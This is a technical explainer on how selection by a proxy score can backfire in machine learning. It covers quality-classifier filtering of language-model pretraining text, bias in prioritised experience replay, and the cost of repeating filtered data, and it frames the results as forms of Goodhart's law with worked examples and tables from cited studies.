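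RHO-LOSS avoids a single limit by estimating each example's irreducible error separately. This screens out mislabelled examples only if the wrong labels are unpredictable. If annotators consistently labelled wolves as dogs, a model trained on a holdout set from the same source would learn to predict the wrong labels. RHO-LOSS would then select those images as useful examples that the current model had not yet learned. The holdout labels therefore have to be more reliable than the training labels wherever mistakes are systematic.

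## Why can stricter quality filtering make a language model worse?

Web pages don't come with quality labels, so many developers of language models choose training pages with a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how much it resembles text they trust. Training on only the high-scoring pages usually produces a better language model than training on all of them, but past some point a stricter filter can make the model worse.

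### From a trusted corpus to a filter

To build a quality classifier, developers collect documents from a trusted corpus, such as Wikipedia or a set of books, and a sample of raw web text, usually from the public archive Common Crawl. They then train a shallow model to tell the two apart, since such a model needs little enough compute to run on billions of documents. One common choice is fastText, which averages numerical representations of a document's words and largely ignores their order. The classifier gives each document a score s between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the document came from the trusted corpus. Developers use this estimate of a document's origin as a stand-in for its learning value.

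The simplest filter keeps a fixed share of the documents, such as the top-scoring 10 per cent. OpenAI used a softer rule for GPT-3. For each document, the program draws a random threshold τ from a Pareto distribution with parameter α and keeps the document if τ > 1 − s. If the distribution starts at zero, a document survives with probability

(2 − s)^−α

At α = 1, a document scoring 0.9 has a 91 per cent chance of being kept and one scoring 0 has a 50 per cent chance. At α = 8, the chances are 47 and 0.4 per cent. A higher α therefore makes the filter stricter, although even a strict setting keeps a few low-scoring documents.

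### Gao's experiment

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested the common assumption that discarding more web text always leaves better training data. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's classifier, so he trained a fastText model to separate Common Crawl from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. He applied GPT-3's soft filtering rule at six strengths, which discarded about 41, 64, 76, 83, 88 and 93 per cent of documents. GPT-3's filter had discarded about 98.7 per cent.

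Gao took 40 GB of text from each filter's output and trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on each sample for 25,000 steps. He tested the models on 13 tasks without any further training. Average accuracy rose as the filter became stricter, then fell. Accuracy on several tasks stayed near chance or varied too much to show a trend, but on most of the others it also rose and then fell. On almost every task, the model trained with the strictest filter was not the best.

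A stricter filter normally leaves less text, which could make a model worse. Gao ruled this out by starting with more raw text when the filter was stricter. If the documents kept are of average length, 40 GB of filtered text requires about 68 GB of raw text at α = 1 and about 580 GB at α = 8. All models were trained on the same amount of text for the same number of steps, so stricter filtering did not make them repeat data more often. The decline must therefore come from which documents the filter kept. However, the 40 GB sets may still differ in variety, and a model may learn less from similar pages than from varied ones.

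The height of the peak is less certain than its existence. Gao's error bars reflect the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs, and one unlucky run with a strict filter could lower results on several tasks at once.

### Regressional or extremal?

Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, "specifically regressional Goodharting". The label fits Manheim and Garrabrant's verbal definition, because the filter also selects for the gap between resemblance and quality. But it doesn't fit their simple model, where the score is quality plus normal noise, because average quality in that model keeps rising with the threshold.

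A year later, Gao interpreted a similar curve differently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, he, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against an imperfect reward model and found that the true reward rose and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. They give the example of a reward model that learns to prefer longer answers because ordinary answers are better when longer, and then keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

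Gao's second experiment with filtered text also suggests an extremal effect. He trained another classifier to distinguish books from OpenWebText and used it to measure the share of book-like text in each filtered set. He reasoned that this share should rise if the filter selected good text in general, because low-quality pages look nothing like books, and fall if the filter selected text that resembled OpenWebText2. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier.

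As the filter discarded more data, book-like text declined before performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel. The gap between the two declines was about 20 percentage points of discarded data. Medical text also declined slightly before performance on PubmedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

However, a classifier with only two categories must also put spam and product listings in one of them, so some of the "book-like" text that the filter removed may not have resembled a book.

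Manheim and Garrabrant describe a situation that fits these results, where the regulator ignores an additional cause of the metric. Here, that cause could be similarity in topic and style to pages shared on Reddit. If this similarity is normally distributed and independent of quality, it only adds to the noise in the simple model, so an ignored cause is not enough to explain a decline.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, ignoring a cause produces model insufficiency, a form of the extremal effect, if that cause is distributed differently from the errors the regulator assumed. Something similar seems plausible for web text. Fluent sentences and clean formatting separate OpenWebText2 from the worst of Common Crawl, so a mild filter removes mostly bad pages. The remaining pages differ less in quality but still vary in topic and style, so a stricter filter selects mainly for those. This would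 explain why the share of book-like text held steady at first and then dropped.

Heavy-tailed errors could also make quality rise and then fall as selection gets stricter. But if the errors were independent of the kind of text, stricter selection would move the mix of text back towards that of the raw crawl, rather than push out book-like and medical text in particular.

Average performance can also fall when every document the filter keeps is good. In the following illustration, a model has two tasks, and its performance on each is the square root of the share of its training text relevant to that task. Articles are relevant to one task, books to the other, and junk to neither.

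| Filter | Junk | Articles | Books | Article task | Book task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Mild | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Strict | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Strictest | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The strictest filter removes all the junk, but average performance is no better than without a filter. Judging by the article task alone, stricter filtering would always seem better.

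"Extremal" therefore seems a better label than "regressional" for Gao's result, though his experiments don't establish the mechanism. His explanation, that the classifier's objective is misaligned with actual quality, fits either label. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) similarly attributes the decline to filtering objectives that represent good text poorly.

### Does filtered text resemble the trusted corpus?

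Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *The data-quality illusion* that training a model on text selected by a quality classifier often does not make it better at predicting the trusted corpus, even though the classifier selects text similar to that corpus. They represented each document's content as a list of 384 numbers. For each of several trusted datasets, they trained a simple classifier on these lists to distinguish that dataset from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on top-scoring shares of the web corpus of different sizes. The corpus was large enough that no model had to repeat text.

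They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, which consists of grade-school science questions, and loss on the trusted dataset. With four of the five trusted datasets, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter: OpenOrca, which contains answers written by GPT models; KnowledgePile, which contains scientific blogs and papers; a mixture of synthetic instructions and Reddit explanations; and ARC-Easy itself. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dropped at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised.

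As filtering became stricter, the loss on the trusted dataset instead fell and then rose for every dataset except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict filtering produced models that predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. If a model reproduced its training data perfectly, a higher loss on the trusted text would mean that the filtered text had moved further away from it. Real models are imperfect, but the rise in loss is still strong evidence that stricter filtering did not simply bring the training data closer to the trusted corpus.

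Nait Saada and colleagues explain the disagreement by what an ideal classifier computes:

s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x))

Here p_T(x) is the probability of document x in the trusted corpus and p_W(x) is its probability in the web corpus. Ranking by s is the same as ranking by the ratio p_T / p_W, so a document scores high only if it is much more probable in the trusted corpus than in the web corpus. Suppose one kind of document makes up 10 per cent of both corpora, while another makes up 1 per cent of the trusted corpus and 0.1 per cent of the web corpus. The common kind scores 0.5 and the rare kind scores 0.91. A strict filter keeps the rare kind and discards the common one, even though the common kind is ten times as frequent in the trusted corpus.

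Nait Saada and colleagues found further support for this explanation when they divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the models' loss kept falling on the highest-scoring tenths but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring ones. The highest-scoring tenths were also the most similar to ARC-Easy, which would explain why accuracy improved while the average loss on KnowledgePile got worse.

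Importance sampling draws web documents so that their overall distribution resembles that of a trusted corpus. With OpenOrca as the trusted corpus, it gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than classifier filtering did, but lower accuracy on ARC-Easy. Classifier filtering can therefore be useful for reasons other than those its designers had in mind.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca to select the top 20 per cent of the web corpus. They then treated this selection as a new trusted corpus and filtered again, keeping the top 1 per cent. Training on the 20 per cent selection gave an accuracy of 50.1 per cent, while training on the 1 per cent selection gave 53.8 per cent. They conclude that filtered text can be better than the high-quality set, even when there is plenty of both. But the "trusted" corpus was itself filtered web text, so the result may only show that strict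 filtering beat mild filtering on their benchmark.

They also tested whether the score behaves like a measure of quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, they argue, training on the cleaner one should sometimes improve predictions even on the dirtier one, because clean data makes learning easier. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when the classifier ranked the datasets. When they split the web corpus into score ranges, training on middle-scoring documents gave better predictions of the top 5 per cent than training on the top 5 per cent did. They suggest that the middle range may be more diverse.

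These results are compatible with Gao's, even though accuracy usually kept rising. Most of the accuracy measurements use ARC-Easy, and one benchmark can improve while others get worse, as in the illustration with articles and books. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using quality filters mainly to remove bad text at scale, rather than to isolate a tiny "golden" subset.

### Length and style can raise a score

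Nait Saada and colleagues identified document length as one ignored cause. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on OpenOrca gave higher scores to shorter documents. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web examples.

Style can have a similar effect. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, studied three classifiers that imitate a large language model's ratings of educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They had another language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 on the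 other two. About 5 to 7 per cent of documents originally scored 2 or lower but passed a threshold of 3 after the rewrite.

Some of this increase may be justified, because clearer presentation can make a document more useful for training, and developers do use rewritten web text. But the language model's ratings also seem too high. Human annotators scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose these documents because their scores changed most after rewriting, so the average gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

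### Where other studies find the best threshold

Several recent studies have also found that the strictest filter is not always the best. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, scored web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and compared keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent. The strictest filter was best for small training runs, but the best share rose to a projected 30 per cent as compute increased. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar shift, from the top three quality tiers to the top six, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the unfiltered pool eventually gave the lowest loss. However, Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend with compute in their experiments.

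*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that performance in French improved as the quality threshold rose to the 90th percentile. At the 95th, it was about 1 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be noise. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) compares keeping 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the data, and reports that the best share depended on the classifier's training examples. Keeping only 10 per cent worked well with classifiers trained on one set of examples, while keeping more worked better with those trained on another.

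Other studies found no decline. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) found that a threshold at the 70th percentile consistently beat one at the 60th, but it did not test stricter ones. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) provides stronger evidence. For German, training repeatedly on small, strictly filtered subsets worked better than training once on larger, less filtered ones, and performance was still improving after seven passes. Stricter filtering therefore does not always cause a decline at the selection strengths developers use.

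### The best text depends on the task

In Gao's experiment, the best filtering threshold differed between tasks, such as LAMBADA and PiQA, which tests physical common sense. He suggests that the features the filter selects for have mostly accidental correlations with different kinds of text, so it removes too much or too little of the text each task needs. He therefore does not expect his thresholds to carry over to other tasks, classifiers or datasets.

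Mizrahi and colleagues show that the choice of target matters strongly even when the threshold stays the same. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10 per cent of a web corpus, selected for similarity to either one benchmark or all ten. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the benchmarks and the average over all ten.

| Text selected for | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
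|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. Selecting data for HellaSwag gave the best HellaSwag score in the table but the worst MMLU and TriviaQA scores.

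Familiar sources of good text were not always good targets either. Selecting pages similar to English Wikipedia gave an average benchmark score of 55.9 per cent, almost the same as the 56.0 per cent without filtering, while selecting pages similar to GitHub code gave only 52.3 per cent. Errors independent of a page's value cannot make selection worse than no selection, so the GitHub result must have another cause, such as a mismatch between the target and the benchmarks.

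In a longer training run, targeting all ten benchmarks gave the highest average on those benchmarks, at 66.5 per cent, but only 44.2 per cent on 39 other tasks. A standard quality filter scored 64.8 and 46.3 per cent respectively. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, because the benchmarks became a worse measure of general ability once they guided data selection. They do not specify which variant of the law they mean.

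They also found no sign that better filters converge on the same "high-quality" documents. The standard filter and one targeting the 39 other tasks performed almost equally well on both groups of tasks, yet had only 32 per cent of the documents in their top tenth in common.

Learning value here means a drop in loss on particular evaluation data. Training on a page of code may lower the loss on programming questions and raise it on stories, so no single quality score can rank that page correctly for both.

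## How does replaying by priority change what the priority measures?

Each replay changes the network, so training on high-scoring transitions can change how the score relates to learning value, even when there is only one action and the reward is random.

### A reward that comes one time in ten

Suppose an action always ends the game and earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, or 0 otherwise. The replay buffer holds 1,000 transitions from this action, 100 wins and 900 misses. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 and samples transitions in proportion to |δ| (α = 1), with up-to-date scores and no importance weights. The table shows the estimate as it rises. The learning values use a step size of 0.1 and measure the squared error on new outcomes of the same action.

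| Estimate | Score of a win | Score of a miss | Draws that are wins | Learning value of a win | Learning value of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | +0.010 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% | −0.011 | +0.004 |

At the start the score works perfectly, because only wins have any learning value and the agent replays only wins. When the estimate reaches 0.1, it is correct and no transition has any learning value left. But a win now has nine times the error of a miss, so wins get half the draws although they make up a tenth of the buffer. The average reward among the drawn transitions is therefore 0.5, so the estimate keeps rising.

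The estimate settles at 0.25, where a quarter of the draws are wins, whereas uniform sampling from the same buffer would have settled at 0.1. A win still has three times the priority of a miss, even though training on a win now makes the estimate worse and training on a miss improves it.

### Sampling by error as a change of loss

The value of 0.25 follows from a general result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that changing how often an agent draws each transition has the same expected effect as changing the loss function and sampling uniformly.

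With the squared-error loss ½δ², an update moves the estimate by the step size times δ. If the agent draws transition i with probability |δᵢ| / Σₖ |δₖ|, its expected update is proportional to

Σᵢ |δᵢ| · δᵢ

Uniform sampling gives the same sum if the loss is ⅓|δ|³, because an update on that loss moves the estimate in proportion to |δ| · δ. The two expected updates differ only by the average |δ| in the buffer, a factor that is the same for every transition, so they point in the same direction and settle at the same estimate.

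For the reward in the example, uniform sampling with squared error settles where the upward pull of the wins balances the downward pull of the misses:

0.1 · (1 − q) = 0.9 · q, so q = 0.1

With the cubic loss, each pull grows with the square of the error:

0.1 · (1 − q)² = 0.9 · q², so 1 − q = 3q and q = 0.25

Fujimoto and colleagues also cover the softening exponent α and the importance-weight exponent β. If the loss is proportional to |δ|^τ, then PER has the same expected direction as uniform sampling with a loss of power

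τ + α − αβ

With squared error, τ is 2. The next table applies the formula to the example.

| α | β | Power of the equivalent loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |

The third row uses the settings that Schaul and colleagues had at the start of training on Atari. A power above 2 gives outliers more influence than they have on a mean, so the estimate is too high if the rare outcome is good and too low if it is bad.

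In *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) independently proved the cubic case for labelled data. They regard it as a reason why prioritising helps, because the cubic loss has a steeper slope than the squared loss while errors are large. In their example, 1,000 predictions are each wrong by 2. The cubic loss brings the average error down to 0.57 at least as fast as the squared loss, but with equal step sizes it then takes nearly five times as long to go from 0.57 to 0.1.

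However, we can learn little about sampling from their example. If every error is 2, every priority is the same, so prioritised sampling is uniform sampling and can't be any faster. The cubic loss is faster because its updates are longer, and prioritised sampling matches only the direction of those updates.

### What the importance weights restore

Schaul and colleagues knew that prioritising changes the solution to which the estimates converge, and they added importance weights to correct this. At β = 1, the weight of a drawn transition is 1 / (N · P(i)). Its expected contribution to the update is then

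P(i) · δᵢ / (N · P(i)) = δᵢ / N

With full importance-sampling correction, each transition's expected contribution to the update is the same as under uniform sampling, so the estimate in the example returns to 0.1. But the correction also removes any changes to the expected update that would have helped. At a given moment, with fixed scores, a fully weighted PER agent differs from one that samples uniformly only in the variance of its updates.

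That difference can still matter. When the estimate in the example is 0.1, uniform sampling produces an update of +0.9 one time in ten and −0.1 otherwise (before multiplying by the step size), with a variance of 0.09. Prioritised sampling with α = 1 and full weights produces +0.18 or −0.18 with equal probability. Both average zero, but prioritised sampling reduces the variance to 0.032. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that equal-sized updates have the lowest variance of any sampling rule with the same expected update. Their proof concerns the error at the network's output and does not account for how strongly each transition affects the parameters.

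The correction is often incomplete in practice. Schaul and colleagues increased β to 1 only by the end of training, because they hypothesised that a small bias does little harm while the policy and the targets are still changing. Many programs also divide the weights by the largest one in the current minibatch. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that this divisor varies between minibatches, which changes the expected update. With a minibatch of one transition, every weight becomes 1 and β has no effect.

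Their 2026 experiments show that partial correction can lead an agent to prefer the worse action. In one task, a safe action always gives a reward of 2, and a risky one gives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. By Fujimoto and colleagues' formula, an agent with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would value the risky action at about 3.3 and prefer it until β passed about 0.7. Consistent with this prediction, the PER agents eventually learned to choose the safe action as β rose from 0.4 towards 1, but their success rate averaged 61 per cent over all of training, compared with 98 per cent for uniform replay.

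Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also tested a correction called SAMPLE. The agent selects a transition by priority, then replaces it with one drawn uniformly from all stored transitions with the same state and action. Like PER, SAMPLE replays some state-action pairs more than others, but it doesn't favour unusual outcomes within a pair. At α = 0.6 and a fixed β of 0.4, SAMPLE's average return in the task with the risky action was 0.95 higher than PER's. At β = 1 the gap disappeared. The same happened in a task with two chains of states, but results on a slippery grid were too variable to show whether it did there. Full weights (β = 1) thus seem to correct most of the harm, even though the agent still draws rare outcomes too often.

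They then added rare penalties to MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. During training, each positive reward had a 2 per cent chance of falling by 30 and otherwise rose slightly, so its average stayed the same. The table shows average returns over training, measured on the original games.

| Game | Uniform | PER | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
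| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| SpaceInvaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

The formula makes the size of the collapse less surprising. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, where these agents started, it gives an estimate of about −0.04 for a reward that averages 1, so scoring a point would seem slightly worse than doing nothing. SAMPLE prevented most of the harm, but it did not clearly beat uniform replay on any game and was worse on Freeway. The test was also hard for PER, because the researchers had chosen each method's learning rate on the games without penalties.

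### Changing the loss instead of the weights

If sampling and loss are interchangeable, a designer can also remove the bias by choosing a loss to suit the sampling rule. Fujimoto and colleagues do this with loss-adjusted prioritised replay (LAP), which uses the priority

max(|δ|^α, 1)

together with the Huber loss. This is squared error for errors up to 1 and a straight line above that. Errors below 1 all have the same priority, so for them the method is the same as uniform sampling with squared error. Above 1, the straight line makes every update the same size, but the agent draws larger errors more often. The equivalent loss there has the power 1 + α, which is never more than 2, so LAP needs no importance weights to keep outliers in check.

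Its companion, the prioritised approximation loss (PAL), samples uniformly and puts the whole effect into the loss:

- ½δ² for errors up to 1
- |δ|^(1+α) / (1 + α) for larger errors

The program divides both by the average LAP priority in the buffer. LAP and PAL then have the same expected update, so comparing them shows the effect of the sampling. Comparing PER with uniform replay does not isolate that effect, because the expected update can differ as well as the sampling.

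Fujimoto and colleagues added each method to TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, and trained it on five simulated robot tasks with ten runs each. The table gives average final scores.

| Task | TD3, uniform | With PER | With LAP | With PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
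| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| Humanoid | 6,438 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |

LAP and PAL did not differ meaningfully on any task. On Humanoid, the hardest task, both did far better than PER and plain TD3. The gain there must come from the changed loss, since PAL does not use prioritised sampling. Fujimoto and colleagues believe that the bias towards outliers explains why PER did badly on robot tasks in earlier work. This is plausible, but in their results PER was clearly worse than plain TD3 only on Humanoid.

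The results on Atari were different. LAP beat PER on nine of ten games, with a mean gain of 53 per cent and a median gain of 25 per cent, while PAL did worse than PER on six of the ten. Since LAP and PAL have the same expected update, prioritised sampling itself seems to help on these games. Earlier comparisons could not establish this because the agents also differed in step size. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that sampling matters more on Atari because some of the games have rare rewards or require planning further ahead.

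Neither method estimates the mean correctly when errors are large. For the risky action that gives a reward of 100 one time in a hundred, LAP with α = 0.6 would settle at about 0.16 instead of the true mean of 1. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof calculate that uniform sampling with the plain Huber loss would give 0.01. Fujimoto and colleagues accept some of this bias because it makes learning less sensitive to extreme targets, many of which come from the network's errors.

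### Overestimates that may feed on themselves

The equivalence with a cubic loss assumes fixed targets. In practice, the targets depend on the agent's estimates, and updating a neural network for one state can change its estimates for many others. Panahi and colleagues found signs that this combination makes prioritising unstable. In their 50-state corridor with a single reward at the right end, this time without noise, naive PER (which has no importance weights) worked well when the estimates were stored in a table. With a neural network, its error rose sharply early in training before falling to the level of the other prioritised methods.

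They offer a feedback loop as "one possible explanation". The rewarding transition has a large TD-error, so the agent replays it very often. Each update raises the value of the last state, and the network also raises the values of nearby states. If the resulting overestimates produce new TD-errors, the agent replays the nearby transitions more often, and the overestimates spread along the corridor.

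An invented example shows why this could happen with a network but not with a table. The agent values state A at 0.4 and the next state, B, at 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and no reward, the TD-error from A to B is 0.495 − 0.4 = 0.095. One update raises A's value to 0.45.

- In a table, B stays at 0.5, and the TD-error falls to 0.045.
- In a network, the same update might also raise B to 0.54. The TD-error then falls only to 0.085.

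In the network, the transition keeps most of its priority, so the agent soon replays it again and both values keep rising. If they were already too high, each replay makes them less accurate but barely changes the priority. A target network temporarily stops each update from moving the target, because the target uses an older value of B.

Panahi and colleagues tested this by changing how often the program refreshes the target network. Refreshing it after every step, which is the same as having no target network, gave the largest spike. Refreshing it every 100 steps reduced the spike, and every 500 steps reduced it further. At 500, the values changed over time much as they did with a table. The gain over uniform replay was still small, probably because rare refreshes also slow the spread of correct values along the corridor.

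The evidence is stronger for some links in the explanation than for others.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| With a table, naive PER concentrates on the rewarding transition, then on those before it | Observed in one run |
| With a network, sampling follows a similar but more even pattern | Observed in one run |
| The network's error rises early under naive PER | Observed, averaged over 30 runs |
| Using the network's current estimates as targets contributes to the rise | Supported by the refresh experiment |
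| Replaying the rewarding transition causes the overestimates nearby | Conjecture |
| The overestimates raise TD-errors and attract more replay | Conjecture |

The refresh experiment doesn't show that priorities respond to the overestimates, because a slower target network would dampen runaway values under any sampling rule. Panahi and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility that needs no feedback loop, which is that the network uses much of its capacity on a few transitions and predicts the rest badly. A direct test could take the priorities from a second network trained separately with uniform replay. If the spike remained, feedback through the priorities could not be its cause.

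The spike also may not explain much of PER's general record. Full PER, with its weights and softer exponent, did not produce the spike. Panahi and colleagues refreshed their agents' target networks every 128 steps on the four small control tasks, which should have limited any such loop, but prioritising still brought no gain over uniform replay.

### Out-of-date scores

Most of PER's stored scores are out of date because each network update can also change the errors of transitions the agent did not draw.

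Pan and colleagues used labelled data to measure how much outdated scores hurt training. They trained a small network to fit a noisy curve that oscillates quickly on one side and slowly on the other. Sampling by error worked clearly better when they recomputed every score after each update than when they recomputed only the scores of the drawn examples. They found the same on the Mountain Car control task, where they deliberately used a very small network, with two layers of 16 units, so that each update would disturb many other estimates.

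Recomputing stale scores made little difference in Panahi and colleagues' corridor experiment. It did not shrink the early spike either, so stale scores probably did not cause the spike. With full PER, recomputing too often even made learning worse. Old scores may blur the differences between transitions and so keep sampling closer to uniform, but nobody tested this.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because fresh scores could improve PER without making it better than uniform replay. On Mountain Car, Pan and colleagues compared fresh scores with stale ones, while Panahi and colleagues tested whether a version of naive PER with fresh scores could beat uniform replay. It did not, either on Mountain Car or on the other three tasks. Panahi and colleagues also used a much larger network, with 64 units per layer, and recomputed the scores only every ten steps.

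Pan and colleagues also point out that even freshly recomputed scores cover only the states that the agent has visited. When they cut the training data for the curve to 400 examples, the advantage of prioritising over uniform sampling shrank considerably.

### The same transition twice in one minibatch

Strong prioritisation can also fill a minibatch with copies of one transition. If the corridor agent's value table starts at zero, only the rewarding transition has a non-zero TD-error when the agent first reaches the goal, so naive PER with a minibatch of 64 would draw that transition 64 times.

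Drawing without replacement prevents this. In Panahi and colleagues' corridor task, it helped naive PER slightly when the agent only estimated values in a table, and substantially when the agent also had to choose its moves. By the end of training, naive PER's advantage over uniform replay was almost significant. Drawing without replacement had no clear benefit with neural networks. Combining it with fresh scores gave the best result with a table, but was only barely better than either change alone.

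Exact duplicates within a minibatch are rare in larger problems. When 32 transitions are sampled uniformly from a million, only about one minibatch in 2,000 contains a duplicate. Consistent with this, Fujita (2025) found in *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* that removing duplicates within a minibatch did not improve a uniform-replay agent on Atari. But over many minibatches, chance still causes an agent to draw some transitions too often and others too rarely.

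Fujita's method for prioritised replay tracks how many times the agent has drawn each transition and how many draws the transition's priorities over time would imply. If the actual count exceeds the expected count, the program suppresses the transition until the expected count catches up. Adding the method to an agent that used LAP modestly raised scores on eight of ten Atari games, with ten runs per game. The method reduces random variation in sampling but does not correct the priority itself, because it leaves each transition's intended share of replay unchanged.

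### Which of these are causal effects?

None of these replay studies uses Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, so matching their findings to it requires interpretation. The reward that comes one time in ten fits the subtype in which the regulator intervenes on a shared cause, here the agent's current estimate. As replay changes that estimate, a win's score falls from 1 to 0.75 and its learning value goes from positive to negative.

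Only part of that change comes from prioritising by the score. Uniform replay would also have moved the estimate from 0 to 0.1, where wins have no learning value left. Prioritising moved it further, from 0.1 to 0.25, where their learning value is negative.

The oversampling behind that move is in itself a regressional effect, not a causal one. At an estimate of 0.1, half the draws are wins even if the network never changes, because replaying by priority selects lucky outcomes. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, an online post on the taxonomy, similarly says that a mistaken view of what causes what can lead to a regressional or extremal effect without itself being a causal Goodhart effect. Reading every large TD-error as ignorance is a mistake of that kind.

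If the overestimation loop is real, it is a stronger case of intervening on a shared cause than Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who drills test-taking skills. Each change to the network would also affect which change comes next, and the teacher example has no such feedback.

Stale scores are a weaker example of the causal Goodhart effect. Training updates change a transition's learning value while its stored score stays the same, but this would also happen under uniform replay if the program stored scores. The problem is measurement delay, which PER makes worse for low-scoring transitions by rarely revisiting them. Duplicate draws are not an example of the causal effect, because they do not change what the score measures.

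The direct manipulation subtype does not describe any of these mechanisms either. Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* gives a toy example of this subtype, in which an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise predict its reward. A replay agent has no comparable control over its priorities. It chooses actions for their expected reward, and the priorities change only as a side effect of training.

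## What happens to a sample's value when selection makes it repeat?

A quality classifier rates a web page as if the model will train on it only once. When Gao made his filter stricter, he started with more raw text to avoid extra repetition, but a developer with a limited pool can't do this. If the filter keeps a share f of a pool of P tokens, a model trained on T tokens passes over the kept text T / (f · P) times. When T equals P, keeping a tenth of the pool instead of all of it raises the number of passes from one to ten.

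### How the better sample can lose

Suppose a good sample is worth 1.0 the first time the model trains on it and 20 per cent less each time after that. The model could instead train on a supply of fresh samples worth 0.6 each (these numbers are invented).

| Showing | Value of this showing | Average value so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
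| 5 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

Six showings of the good sample are worth 3.69 in total, slightly more than the 3.60 from six fresh samples. Seven showings are worth 3.95, less than the 4.20 from seven fresh samples. Repeating the good sample is therefore better than using fresh samples only up to six showings.

Repetition becomes wasteful earlier than that. The fourth showing of the good sample is worth 0.51, less than a fresh sample. With seven training steps, the best plan is to show the good sample three times and use four fresh ones, for a total value of 4.84. A developer who compares only the strict filter with no filter would miss this, because the strict filter is still better than no filter at six showings.

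### A filter that stops paying

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, measured such a reversal in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-text pairs from the web. A popular filter, used to build the LAION dataset, kept about 10 per cent of them by selecting pairs whose image and caption an existing CLIP model rated as similar.

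When training used 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 per cent compared with no filtering. The advantage shrank as training continued, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, training had used each kept pair about 32 times, whereas training on the whole pool would have used each pair between three and four times.

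To model the decline, Goyal and colleagues start from a standard formula for a model's error y after n training samples:

y = a · nᵇ + d

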